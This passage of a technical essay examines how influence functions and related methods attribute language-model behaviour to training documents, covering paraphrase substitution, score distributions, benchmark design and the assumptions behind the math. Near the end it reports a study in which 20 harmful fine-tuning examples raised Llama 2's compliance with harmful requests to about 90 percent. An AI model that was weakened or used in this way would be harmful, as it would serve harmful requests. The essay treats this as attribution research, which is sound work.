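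Substitution was less complete in language models. To find out why, Liu, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model, on the same texts, either to classify each text or to predict it. This time, the families consisted of paraphrases that shared almost no five-token sequences with the original. When the model was trained to classify, a test could barely detect whether the training data included the original as well as its paraphrases. The test did only slightly better without paraphrases, so the original had little effect for them to replace. When the model was trained to predict the text, the test could detect the original almost perfectly, with or without paraphrases.

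The difference makes sense because a model learning to predict a text can always gain something from seeing its exact wording again, which a paraphrase doesn't provide. In the news experiment too, replacing the natural near-duplicates with paraphrases cut false alarms to 10 percent, still above the 5 percent the test was set to allow.

Each Pangolin description may still have no noticeable effect of its own. These tests measure how well the model predicts the description's own text, whereas the query is a German reply that contains none of the description's words. Learning one exact wording probably does little to help the model produce German. The Pangolin query is more like the classification task, which depends on content rather than wording, so paraphrases should substitute for one another more fully than the text prediction results suggest.

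Liu, Liu and colleagues also propose a formula for how the effect levels off. With its scale set so that the largest possible effect is 1, it becomes

$$F(k) = \frac{k}{k + c}$$

They fitted c to the image experiments with up to eight near-duplicates and got about 3.5. The formula is exact only for identical copies in a simple statistical model, and they treat it as a rough guide for real networks. Its curve levels off much more slowly than the exponential one. Applied to 300 paraphrases, purely as an illustration, the formula gives a leave-one-out effect of 0.000038. The sum of these effects is then 0.011, which is too small by a factor of almost 90 rather than 2,000. The size of the error therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which can't be determined for paraphrases from the image experiments.

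Contradictory examples had the opposite effect. When the experimenters added copies of a picture with the wrong label, the effect of the correctly labeled picture became easier to detect. Something similar might happen with a false fact that the model's earlier training data contradict, since the first documents stating it would have to overcome that evidence. The experimenters added an S-shaped curve to their model of the effect to cover this case, but the extended model also predicted that the effect would shrink again once there were enough wrong labels. They found no such decline in detection, even with 256 wrong labels.

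### Which documents to leave out of the comparison

All these measurements compare a model with another trained on less, and the result depends on what was left out of the other model's training data. In a footnote, Berglund and colleagues rule out every document with the same information and link this condition to the influence that Grosse and colleagues estimate, but the two differ once there are paraphrases. By the footnote's standard, each of the 300 Pangolin descriptions influenced the German reply, because a model trained on none of them would not have given it. An influence function estimates the effect of adding or removing one copy, which may be close to zero for each description.

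The right comparison depends on the purpose. If the owner of a website asks a developer to delete a page that describes Pangolin, the leave-one-out effect correctly predicts that the model will still answer in German. Someone who wants to know why it answers in German needs the footnote's comparison, although it cannot rank the paraphrases or divide the effect among them. Someone deciding whether to publish the first description of Pangolin needs the effect of adding one document to none.

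The choice matters even when an investigator only wants to pick the most important documents. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) defines a set's contribution by retraining without the whole set, and notes that choosing the documents with the highest individual scores ignores interactions between them. Suppose the investigator may remove 300 documents, and the training set contains 300 unrelated ones that each contribute 0.001. On the first curve, all of these rank above the paraphrases by leave-one-out effect. Removing them has a total effect of about 0.3 if their effects add up, while removing the paraphrases would have had an effect of almost 1.

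Leave-one-out effects may be small in large training sets even when no one has deliberately added paraphrases. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that the output of image generators depends less on any single training example as the training set grows. One reason could be that other examples substitute for the one removed, but each example also makes up a smaller share of a larger training set.

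Removing every document with the same information is harder than the footnote suggests. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40 percent of the passages. The researchers checked a random sample of the passages that the new models could still complete and found near-duplicates of every one in the training data.

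A stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, reduced the share to about 1 percent. Much of what remained was predictable anyway, such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter also removed about 31 percent of all the training data, compared with 0.05 percent for the exact filter. A model trained on two thirds of the data may differ from the original in many other ways, so the change in its output can't be attributed to the passages alone. Even this filter would miss a paraphrase that uses different words. The experimenters suggest that a unit of data could be a collection of similar sequences, but this leaves open how similar the sequences have to be.

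Similarity is the wrong criterion for facts that no document states. The distances from City 50337 to two known cities are different pieces of information, so a document giving one can't replace a document giving the other in the footnote's sense. The two documents can still substitute for each other in training, because any few of the distances are enough to identify the city as Paris. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues created an extreme case of this by fine-tuning models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of a text, in which random tokens replaced up to half of the originals. Different versions were missing different parts, yet the models learned to complete the text word for word. In such a case, one would have to remove every document that bears on the conclusion, and someone who doesn't yet know the conclusion can't find those documents by comparing texts.

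## How influence is distributed over a corpus and what a ranked list leaves out

An investigator who can't find the relevant documents by comparing texts can still score every training document for influence and read the ones at the top. How much she learns depends on how the scores are distributed. A list of 20 will contain the documents that matter if a handful account for most of the influence on a query, but if that influence is spread over a hundred thousand documents, the list is a small and perhaps misleading sample.

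### The first measurements on large models

Grosse and colleagues scored more than five million training sequences of 512 tokens each and examined the 500 highest scores for each query, the top 0.01 percent. Of the mathematical forms they tried, a *power law* fitted these scores best for most queries:

$$P(\text{score} > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Here x_min is the score at which the tail begins, and the exponent α determines how quickly higher scores become rare. Under a power law, each doubling of the score leaves the same fraction of the remaining sequences. Under a normal distribution, that fraction shrinks with each doubling, so extreme scores practically never occur. Statisticians call a power-law tail *heavy*.

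For the shutdown query, the fitted exponent is 2.28, which in the formula means that about one sequence in five remains each time the score doubles. But Grosse and colleagues also state that the standard deviation of this fit is infinite, which is true only if the exponent in the formula is 1.28, one less than the fitted value. In that case about two in five remain. The difference affects the detection arithmetic below, which uses both values.

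Influence was also very unequal across the whole scan. For a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query.

Grosse and colleagues call this distribution highly sparse, yet they also conclude that influence spreads over many sequences. Both are true because 1 percent of a large corpus is still many sequences. In a scan of ten million, it is 100,000, which would take a person more than 40 working weeks to read at one minute each. A list of the top 20 covers 0.0002 percent of the scan.

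The small absolute size of the scores supports the same conclusion. On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 nats were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries plotted. A completion that the model gives a one-in-a-billion probability contains 20.7 nats of information, so a sequence with a score of 0.1 would account for less than half a percent of it. Grosse and colleagues infer that the model learned these completions from the combined contributions of many examples.

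Low scores for individual documents aren't quite enough to show that influence is spread over many different contributions, because a document also scores low when others can substitute for it. Scores can be low whether the influence comes from a thousand different small contributions or fifty copies of one large one.

Single documents may also stand out less in larger models. In one query, an AI assistant asked for false information replies that Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada and has made Nickelback the official government band. Grosse and colleagues show a blog post about Nickelback with a score of 2.57 for the smallest model, which has 810 million parameters, and a political satire with a score of 0.096 for the largest. On four other queries, about trade-offs, inflation, arithmetic and code, the sequence shown for the largest model scores 2 to 10 times lower than the one for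 the smallest. These are not always the top-ranked sequences, so the comparison is rough. The small model's high scores came largely from words shared with the query, so a text search would have found those sequences anyway.

### What counting only positive scores leaves out

Grosse and colleagues calculated the 12 to 52 percent from positive influence scores only, and they warn that this may understate how concentrated the influence is. If many of the scores cancel out as in a random walk, adding up only the positive ones exaggerates their importance, and the researchers know of no good way to correct for this.

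A group of training sequences can have a large effect even if it accounts for a small share of the total positive influence. As an invented example, suppose that each of ten million unrelated sequences raises or lowers the log-probability of a German reply by 0.001 nats at random. The increases add up to about 5,000 nats, but the typical net effect of all ten million sequences is only about 3 nats because most of the changes cancel. If 300 paraphrases together raise the log-probability by 6 nats, they account for about 0.1 percent of the positive influence, but their effect is about twice the typical net effect of all the other sequences combined.

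### Factual questions and reasoning questions

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the measurement on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored five million documents for 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical problems per model, and divided each score by the information content of the completion to make scores comparable across long and short completions.

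Single documents usually had less influence on the mathematical problems than on the factual questions, especially in the larger model. Their influence also varied more from one factual question to another. The sample happened to contain highly influential documents for only some of the factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on a broader set of documents when they reason, with each document contributing less.

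The shape of the distribution seems to support the opposite conclusion. On a plot of score against rank with logarithmic axes, a power law appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means that the top-ranked documents hold more of the influence. For questions that the 35B model answered correctly, the average slope was −0.36 for the mathematical problems and −0.32 for the factual questions. Ruis and colleagues had expected the factual questions to have the steeper slope. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many documents. If so, even plain factual recall is more like the Pangolin case than it might seem.

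They also consider whether noise could explain the larger 35B model's results. Its steepest slope, −0.45, is for a problem about a line through two points, and the top-ranked document for that problem is a web page about a lunar eclipse in 1946. No other query had an unrelated document ranked first, although irrelevant documents appeared more often in the 35B model's rankings than in the 7B model's.

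All of these slopes are fairly shallow. With a slope of −0.36, the first document scores about nine times as high as the 500th, and the top 20 documents hold only about 12 percent of the influence of the top 500. The top 5 percent of all positively scored documents held about 20 percent of the positive influence. If half of the five million documents had positive scores, that top 5 percent would be 125,000 documents.

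Ruis and colleagues also checked whether the top 500 documents for each factual question contained the answer. At least one did for 55 percent of the questions given to the 7B model and 30 percent of those given to the 35B model, which were more obscure. Across all the lists, the answer appeared 30 times for the smaller model and 15 times for the larger one. Each model had 40 lists, with 20,000 entries in total, so these counts amount to roughly one entry in 700 and one in 1,300, respectively.

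The lists were more informative for the mathematical problems, where no document needs to contain the answer. For each of 20 questions about the slope of a line, the 35B model's top 100 included documents explaining the calculation in code or equations. Scores for different slope problems were often strongly correlated, so the same documents recurred across their lists. A list can therefore show signs of an effect that depends on many documents, if the reader knows what kind of document to look for and compares lists for several related queries.

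Ruis and colleagues found evidence that such rankings contain causal information. When they removed documents from a fine-tuning set according to their influence and retrained the model, its accuracy dropped significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. However, the influence scores for the two pretrained models were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 over 36 shared prompts. It's unclear from the correlation alone whether the larger model depends on different documents or much of the score is noise.

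### Subject and style

Newer studies suggest that concentration also depends on the stage of training and on what is being traced. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares the 5 percent of training examples with the highest influence scores to the 5 percent with the lowest, at different points in the training of Pythia models. It measures influence on the model's loss on held-out text from one subject, such as science. Early in training, examples from the same subject were strongly overrepresented among the highest scores, but this pattern later became more diffuse. An investigator who has only the finished model may therefore see a weaker connection between a query and training examples on its subject than existed when the model first learned that subject.

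*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) tests attribution of a text's factual content and of its style. On style, the proposed method performed about as well as a text-similarity baseline when the test used only a few top-ranked documents, and better when it used more. The paper interprets this as a sign that style typically comes from several training samples rather than one passage. The result is consistent with that explanation, but the test compares methods and doesn't directly measure how influence is distributed. The same pattern would appear if the proposed method were just better at ranking documents below the first few places.

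### How far a document has to stand out

To see what a ranked list misses, suppose that ten million documents have nothing to do with the query and that their scores follow a normal distribution. The spread includes errors of the method and small accidental influences. To rank in the top 20, a document must score more than about 4.6 standard deviations above the background average, a level that only two in a million background documents reach.

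Now suppose someone has already named 300 documents, such as the descriptions of Pangolin, and asks whether their average score is unusually high. If the errors in the scores are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the average is 1/√300, or 0.058 standard deviations. An average of 0.17 is then three standard errors above the background, which a group of unrelated documents would reach by chance about once in 740 tries. On average, the documents in the group need to be only about 1/27 as far above the background as a document that has to make the list on its own.

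An average of 0.17 would be hard to see in the individual scores, because it would put only about 170 of the 300 documents in the upper half of the ranking, compared with 150 by chance. The test requires the measured average to exceed three standard errors, so it would detect a true average of 0.17 only about half the time. It would detect a true average of 0.29 about 98 percent of the time.

The table gives the expected results for stronger groups, on the same assumptions.

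| Average score of the 300 documents, in standard deviations | Distance of the group average from the background, in standard errors | Group members expected in the top 20 | Group members expected in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.006 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 17 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 35 | 1.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 52 | 11 | 54 |

At an average of 1, the evidence for the group is overwhelming, but 19 out of 20 lists would contain none of its members. Reading 500 documents instead of 20 helps little, because the investigator would often still find nothing and could easily overlook a single paraphrase among 499 other texts. Members of the group begin to appear reliably only when the average reaches about 2.

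The calculation assumes that all 300 documents have the same expected score. If the influence is uneven, the list is more likely to reveal the group, and it misses the group only if the influence is spread thinly enough. An average of 0.17 over 300 documents is a total of 52 standard deviations. If ten documents shared this total equally, each would score 5.2 on average, and most of them would be near the top of the list.

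The test of the average works only because someone chose the group before looking at the scores. Anyone who searches many groups will find some whose averages exceed three standard errors by chance.

### Heavy tails and shared errors

Real scores don't follow a normal distribution, at least not at the top. In the example above, the document in 20th place scores only about 1.2 times as high as the one in 500th place. The exponent that Grosse and colleagues fitted to the shutdown query gives a ratio of about 4 if their formula is taken literally, and about 12 if the smaller exponent is correct. The slopes that Ruis and colleagues found imply a ratio of about 3, which is closer to the literal reading, although they come from other models and queries.

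A heavy tail therefore makes it harder for a document of moderate influence to rank near the top, and harder still as the corpus grows. If the background grows from ten million documents to a billion, the influence needed to reach the top 20 rises from 4.6 to 5.5 standard deviations under a normal distribution. Under a power law, the same growth multiplies the required influence by 7.5 for an exponent of 2.28 and by 37 for an exponent of 1.28.

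Heavy tails also make the group average less reliable, because one extreme score can outweigh the other 299. With an exponent of 1.28, the fitted law has an infinite standard deviation, so the usual standard error is meaningless. The average would still converge as the group grew, but much more slowly. Replacing each score with its percentile in the ranking solves this problem. Whatever the shape of the tail, an unrelated group has an expected average percentile of 50 with a standard error of 1.7, so an average of 55 is again three standard errors above chance.

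Correlated errors are harder to deal with. If the errors of any two members of the group have correlation ρ, the standard error of the average becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 299\rho}{300}}$$

A correlation of 0.01 doubles the standard error, so the group needs an average of 0.35 instead of 0.17. With a correlation of 0.1, it needs 0.96. Adding more paraphrases would hardly help, because the standard error never falls below √ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Even a million documents with a correlation of 0.1 would need an average of 0.95.

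Errors in the influence scores of paraphrases are likely to be correlated, since paraphrases share a subject, a format and often a generator. Scores can depend strongly on form. In the 7B model that Ruis and colleagues studied, the influence scores for a question about the chemical symbol for gold and for one about the larva of a housefly had a correlation of 0.63, though the questions have little in common except that both begin with "what" and have a short answer in quotation marks. If a method's scores depend on such features, all 300 descriptions of Pangolin could score slightly high for a reason unrelated to German.

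Comparing Pangolin's descriptions with descriptions of another chatbot, written in the same way, would remove much of this error, because the two sets should share most of their accidental features. Another approach is to vary the query. Sindlinger and colleagues take the influence of a training sentence on a correct test sentence and subtract its influence on an incorrect version that differs only in the property of interest, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out.

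Training adds another source of noise. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which studies how Wikipedia advocacy shapes the values of language models, uses a method called MAGIC to calculate how much each document contributed by going back through the saved steps of a fine-tuning run. The scores depend on the order in which the model saw the documents, and a method's own checks can miss this noise. When the experimenters tested the scores by leaving out five subsets of documents, all ten runs passed with a perfect rank correlation, although pilot work had indicated that scores from a single run can be unreliable. The experimenters pool five runs to compare groups of documents, and they trust an individual document's rank only if it recurs in a substantial share of the runs. Pooling reduces the noise from training order but doesn't correct errors that the method repeats in every run.

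### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence it

The argument so far has assumed that the investigator wants to find the documents that state the fact, but these may not be the ones with the highest influence. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested this by applying TrackStar, a gradient-based method, to all 365 million passages in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. The scans by Grosse and Ruis covered only part of the corpus.

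They measured *attribution*, in their narrower sense of the word, and *influence* using 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in. For attribution, they checked whether at least one of the ten top-ranked passages stated the fact. For influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the ten passages separately, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose, and averaged the increases.

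| Method, searching all 365 million passages | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a standard keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

TrackStar was better than keyword search at finding passages that change the model's answer, but worse at finding passages that state the fact. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

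Many of TrackStar's top-ranked passages supported an answer indirectly. For a prompt about the city where an Ethiopian named Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor whose first name was Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages strengthen general expectations, for example about names and nationalities, which the model uses when it has little information about the person. Other top-ranked passages were irrelevant, such as an advertisement for a podcast about the film *Happy Gilmore*, which ranked first for a prompt about the city where Cadillac was formed.

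The share of top-ranked passages that stated the fact also depended on how often the fact appeared in the training data. It was close to 40 percent when between 100 and 1,000 passages named both the subject and the answer, and lower when more than 10,000 did. Chang and colleagues offer two explanations. Some of the most frequent "facts" are errors in the data, such as that a place called "City" is in the United States. The model may also learn very common facts early in training, after which the passages that state them produce only small gradients. The second explanation would be an instance of substitution in ordinary web text, where passages stating a fact rank lower because there are so many of them.

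The influence test can't show whether these documents matter as a group. It adds one passage to a model that has already finished training, so substitution can hide the effect of any passage that states a fact the model has already learned well. The passages found by keyword search could therefore each have a small effect but a very large effect together. Comparing them as a group with the passages TrackStar selected would require removing each set and retraining, which Chang and colleagues rule out for a full pretraining run because it would take too much compute.

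A method that looks reliable among a few hundred candidates may be useless in a real corpus. TRAK had done well on a test in which each fact came with only 300 unrelated candidates. When Chang and colleagues reproduced this result, the reciprocal of the first correct sentence's rank averaged 0.401 (1 would mean that a correct sentence always came first). When TRAK had to search all 19.6 million sentences, the average fell to 0.001. They trace most of the failure to how TRAK computes and scales gradients, and methods that correct this do much better.

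### Why a benchmark built on single sources can't reveal a missed group

Researchers usually test attribution by planting information in a known document and checking whether a method finds that document. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) did this with 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things. They trained nine open models on the articles, asked each model short questions about them, and used different methods to rank the articles by how well each supported the model's answers.

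Each article in the test comes with reworded versions and with *anti-documents*, which keep the subject and much of the wording but lack the facts needed for the answer. A method that responds only to similar wording will rank the anti-documents highly. Some questions are also disguised, for instance by role-play or irrelevant text.

A method scores a hit if any valid version of the source is among its top ten results. The best of eleven text-search methods scored a hit on 37.3 percent of questions on average. Li and colleagues trained a ranking model for this task, using the language model's internal activations as well as the text, and it reached 52.2 percent. It scored 77.2 percent on direct questions but only 17.7 percent on indirect questions about the fact, which most resemble the harder Pangolin test.

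None of these methods estimates what would happen if a document were left out of training. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading a high rank as proof that a document caused an answer. Their results are about how well one can find a source text, which is useful for an audit but different from estimating influence.

The benchmark would be a poor test of group influence even if it included influence functions. When one article is the only source of a fact, no other document can supply the fact if that article is removed. The article's leave-one-out effect is therefore the fact's entire effect, and these are the best possible conditions for a ranking of single documents. A method could do very well on such facts and still fail completely on a fact stated in 300 documents.

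The reworded versions don't change this, because one of them is enough for a hit. Imagine three methods applied to a fact with 300 paraphrases:

- One puts a single paraphrase in the top ten, along with nine irrelevant documents, and scores a hit.
- Another fills the top ten with paraphrases and also scores a hit.
- A third has no paraphrase in the top ten, but raises the average score of all 300 by one standard deviation. It scores a miss, although the sum of its scores contains extremely strong evidence for the group.

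A larger group of paraphrases can also raise the hit rate simply because it has more chances to place one on the list. If each of the 300 paraphrases had an independent 0.5 percent chance of making the list, the list would contain 1.5 of them on average, and the method would score a hit 78 percent of the time. Chang and colleagues count hits in the same way, so TrackStar's 51.5 percent doesn't measure how many of the supporting passages it ranked highly. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using recall, which takes every relevant document into account.

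Sindlinger and colleagues start with the group instead. They remove every training sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a statement of one fact, and train a second model on the rest. If the second model no longer gets a test sentence right, the removed set mattered, and they can check whether its sentences have high influence scores. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, though they did not always have the property.

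This design requires that particular examples carry the property, so it leaves out effects that emerge only from a combination of examples. Besides reading the top of each ranking, Sindlinger and colleagues check whether the removed sentences as a whole favor the correct answer over the incorrect one, and whether the remaining sentences show no such preference. This check can detect influence that a hit rate can't. For example, a set of 300 paraphrases whose scores average one standard deviation above the background could pass it even if none of them appeared in a top-ranked list.

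## What influence functions assume about linearity and convergence

Averaging the scores of 300 paraphrases reveals the group only if those scores are systematically higher than the scores of unrelated documents. That depends on how well an influence function describes what happened in training. Its derivation makes several assumptions, all of which may fail when 300 documents teach the same fact.

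### The derivation

Let J(θ) be the average loss over the N training documents. Give one document z some extra weight ε and let training minimize the result:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\, J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) \,\right]$$

Here θ(0) is the original model θ*, and setting ε = −1/N removes z. The equation treats the trained parameters as a function of one document's weight, so it assumes that the loss has exactly one minimum for each ε. If there were several, two runs on the same data could end with different parameters.

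At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

This step assumes that training has converged. If it stopped early, the gradient is not zero and the equation fails even at ε = 0.

Now differentiate with respect to ε. Because θ(ε) moves as ε changes, the chain rule brings in the Hessian H of J, and at ε = 0 the result is

$$H \, \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^\star) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^\star)$$

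If H is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that θ(ε) is differentiable near ε = 0. H is not invertible if the loss is completely flat in some direction. Multiplying the derivative of θ(ε) at ε = 0 by the query gradient gives the influence function I(z).

Nothing so far is approximate. If the assumptions hold, I(z) is the exact slope of the measurement at ε = 0. The approximation comes with the first-order Taylor step, which extends this slope all the way to removal:

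$$f(\theta(-1/N)) \approx f(\theta^\star) - \frac{I(z)}{N}$$

For a set of documents, the same step lowers all their weights at once and adds up the predicted changes to get the additive group score. Every slope in that sum is calculated for the model trained on all the documents, including the ones in the set.

Removing 300 documents from a training set of ten million removes only 0.003 percent of the weight. Whether that is a small change depends on how much of the gradient and curvature those documents supply in the direction that encodes the fact. They may supply most of it if no other document states the fact.

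### One slope for 300 paraphrases

An invented model with one parameter, θ, shows what happens to the formula. Suppose θ is the strength of the link between Pangolin and German, and each of k paraphrases has the loss log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls toward zero as θ rises. A penalty of 0.2θ² stands for everything else in training that pulls θ back toward zero. With 300 paraphrases, θ settles at about 5. If each unit of θ raises the log-probability of a German reply by one nat, the group effect is about 5 nats.

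At θ = 5, each paraphrase has a gradient of only 0.0067. The curvature is 2.4, and about five sixths of it comes from the paraphrases themselves. The score of one paraphrase is 0.0067 divided by 2.4, or 0.0028 nats. This is correct as a leave-one-out effect, but it becomes a worse and worse guide as more paraphrases go:

| Paraphrases removed | Drop predicted by adding scores | Drop after retraining |
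|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.008 nats | 0.008 nats |
| 150 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 270 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| 300 | 0.84 | 5.0 |

The prediction stays accurate until most of the group has been removed. After that, the remaining paraphrases have larger gradients and there is less curvature to limit how far θ moves, and the slope at the starting point reflects neither change. The first paraphrase added to an empty set would have contributed 0.78 nats, about 280 times as much as the last one.

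Influence functions would also underestimate the effect of a unique document. Suppose a single document taught the fact, with a weaker penalty so that θ again settled at 5. Its score would be 0.84, although removing it would lower θ by the full 5 nats. In this model, the scores of the documents that teach a fact always add up to 0.84 if training ends at θ = 5, however many documents there are. Splitting that total among 300 paraphrases lowers each one's rank, but the shortfall from 5 to 0.84 is the same with one document as with 300.

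### Small gradients on facts the model already knows

The shortfall comes largely from *gradient saturation*. A language model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit has size 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Training on a fact raises p for the tokens that state it, so the documents that taught the fact have smaller gradients at the end of training than when the model first saw them.

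In the example, the gradient of a paraphrase falls from 0.5 to 0.0067 as θ rises from 0 to 5. The inverse Hessian can offset some of this drop, because confident predictions also produce less curvature. It can't do this for the 300 paraphrases, whose combined curvature is still larger than the penalty's.

Saturation could explain why Chang and colleagues found fewer supporting passages near the top of their rankings for very common facts. It was also one of the problems that Yu and colleagues corrected to recover lost recall.

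### What the scores measure in a neural network

Neural networks generally violate the first two assumptions of the derivation. These networks often have more parameters than the data can determine, so many settings fit equally well. Developers also stop training before the gradient reaches zero, to save computation and avoid overfitting. Researchers therefore add *damping*, a constant λ that acts as extra curvature in every direction and makes the matrix invertible. Damping also changes the scores: in the one-parameter model, damping of 0.1 would lower the single document's score from 0.84 to 0.06.

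Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the difference between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The *warm-start gap* arises because the estimate starts from the trained model, while retraining starts from scratch and may reach a different minimum.
- The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which keeps the estimated parameters close to the trained ones.
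- The *non-convergence gap* comes from unfinished training. Part of the change after retraining is then simply the effect of training for longer.
- *Linearization error* comes from the Taylor step.
- *Solver error* comes from approximating the product with the inverse Hessian.

They measured each part on networks for several tasks, deleting one random example at a time. The first three parts were the largest, and for most networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. In a small language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest. Linearization was therefore a minor source of error for single documents. But in a test on handwritten digits, linearization error and the warm-start gap both rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data.

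Bae and colleagues call the first three parts gaps because they don't regard them as mistakes. They argue that influence functions are good estimates of something other than retraining, which they name the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). As Grosse and colleagues write it, with θˢ for the final parameters whether or not they have converged, it is

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2 \right]$$

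The term D_i, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the predictions on training document i have moved from those of the final model. It replaces the original training loss, so θˢ is the optimum at ε = 0 whether or not training converged. The last term penalizes moving the parameters. With a negative ε, the PBRF describes how the final model would change if it had to get worse at one document while keeping its other predictions and its parameters nearly the same.

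For one Pangolin description, those other predictions include the ones on 299 paraphrases. A change that weakened the model's knowledge that Pangolin speaks German would shift its predictions on all of them, which the first term penalizes. A low score for the description is therefore accurate for the finished model, but it isn't evidence that the description contributed little while the model was learning the fact.

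For five kinds of network trained on handwritten digits, influence estimates had a rank correlation of between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining from scratch, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the PBRF. Grosse and colleagues also used the PBRF as their standard in tests on models with up to 810 million parameters, because retraining would have taken too much compute. They say they did not examine how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena that interest them.

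They also expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex *circuits* (groups of components that together carry out a computation) and global rearrangements of the model's internal representations. Suppose training on the first hundred descriptions formed a circuit connecting a chatbot's name with its language, and later descriptions only refined it. Small changes to the final parameters would leave the circuit intact, so the scores would not identify the documents that caused it to form. This could be a serious omission if many out-of-context effects have a threshold.

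### When the model saw a document

The formula also uses only the final parameters, so it can't distinguish a document seen on the first day of training from one seen on the last. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) points out that this makes influence functions unsuitable for training in several stages. If a model learns from one data set and then from another, the formula assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both.

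The removal experiment by Berglund and colleagues had two stages, fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. After the second stage, there was no reason to expect the parameters to be optimal for the descriptions. An influence function at the final parameters would estimate how the descriptions affect the model now, but not how they made German replies likely enough for the bonus to reinforce.

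Grosse and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with the shutdown query. The reply came from an assistant that had received further training, but they calculated the scores on models that had only been pretrained, the initial training on general text. They therefore interpret the scores as evidence of how the model first became able to produce such a reply, not of why the finished assistant gave it.

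### Word order, where scores and training agree

Despite these problems, influence scores have matched one surprising result of training experiments. Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. Reversing the order reduced the influence almost to zero, even though the information was the same.

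Training experiments show the same asymmetry, known as the *reversal curse*. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't name A when given B. Lampinen and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of fictional celebrities, and it failed in this way.

A language model's loss on a document comes from predicting each token from the tokens before it, which probably explains the agreement. A sentence that names a celebrity and then describes her trains the model to predict the description from the name. The gradients for predicting the name from the description may have little in common with the gradients from that sentence, so the influence score is small.

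Here the individual scores and the group effect are both low, since training on the whole set didn't teach the reverse direction either. An investigator therefore can't assume that a group of low-scoring documents has a large joint effect. Some of the 300 descriptions may contribute little for the same reason. For example, "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" puts the language before the name, while the query puts the name in the prompt, before the completion. The comparison is imperfect because the completion is a reply written in German and doesn't contain the word "German".

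### Tests on fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, and checked whether influence scores identified the expected training examples. In one test, the fine-tuning data mixed 20 harmful examples with ordinary ones. Those 20 raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered from 0.24 percent to about 90 percent.

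When half the training data were harmful, three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first for 92.5 to 95 percent of Llama 2's harmful replies, but when only 8 percent were harmful, they did so for 0.1 to 7.3 percent, worse than choosing at random. A method that compares the model's internal activations on the reply and on each training example did so for 97.7 percent.

A result below chance suggests that the scores systematically favored the ordinary examples, since random errors alone would not push the success rate below 8 percent. But the test doesn't show that the scores were wrong about leave-one-out effects. Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were the most influential, but measured only the effect of the whole set. If 19 harmful examples have nearly the same effect as 20, each one's leave-one-out effect could be tiny. The activation method finds examples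 of the same kind, which is often what an investigator wants, but it doesn't estimate the effect of removing them.

In one test, they did fine-tune models, using only the examples each method had selected. For recognizing emotions and transforming sentences, the examples chosen by comparing activations produced better models. For simple arithmetic, all the methods did about equally well.

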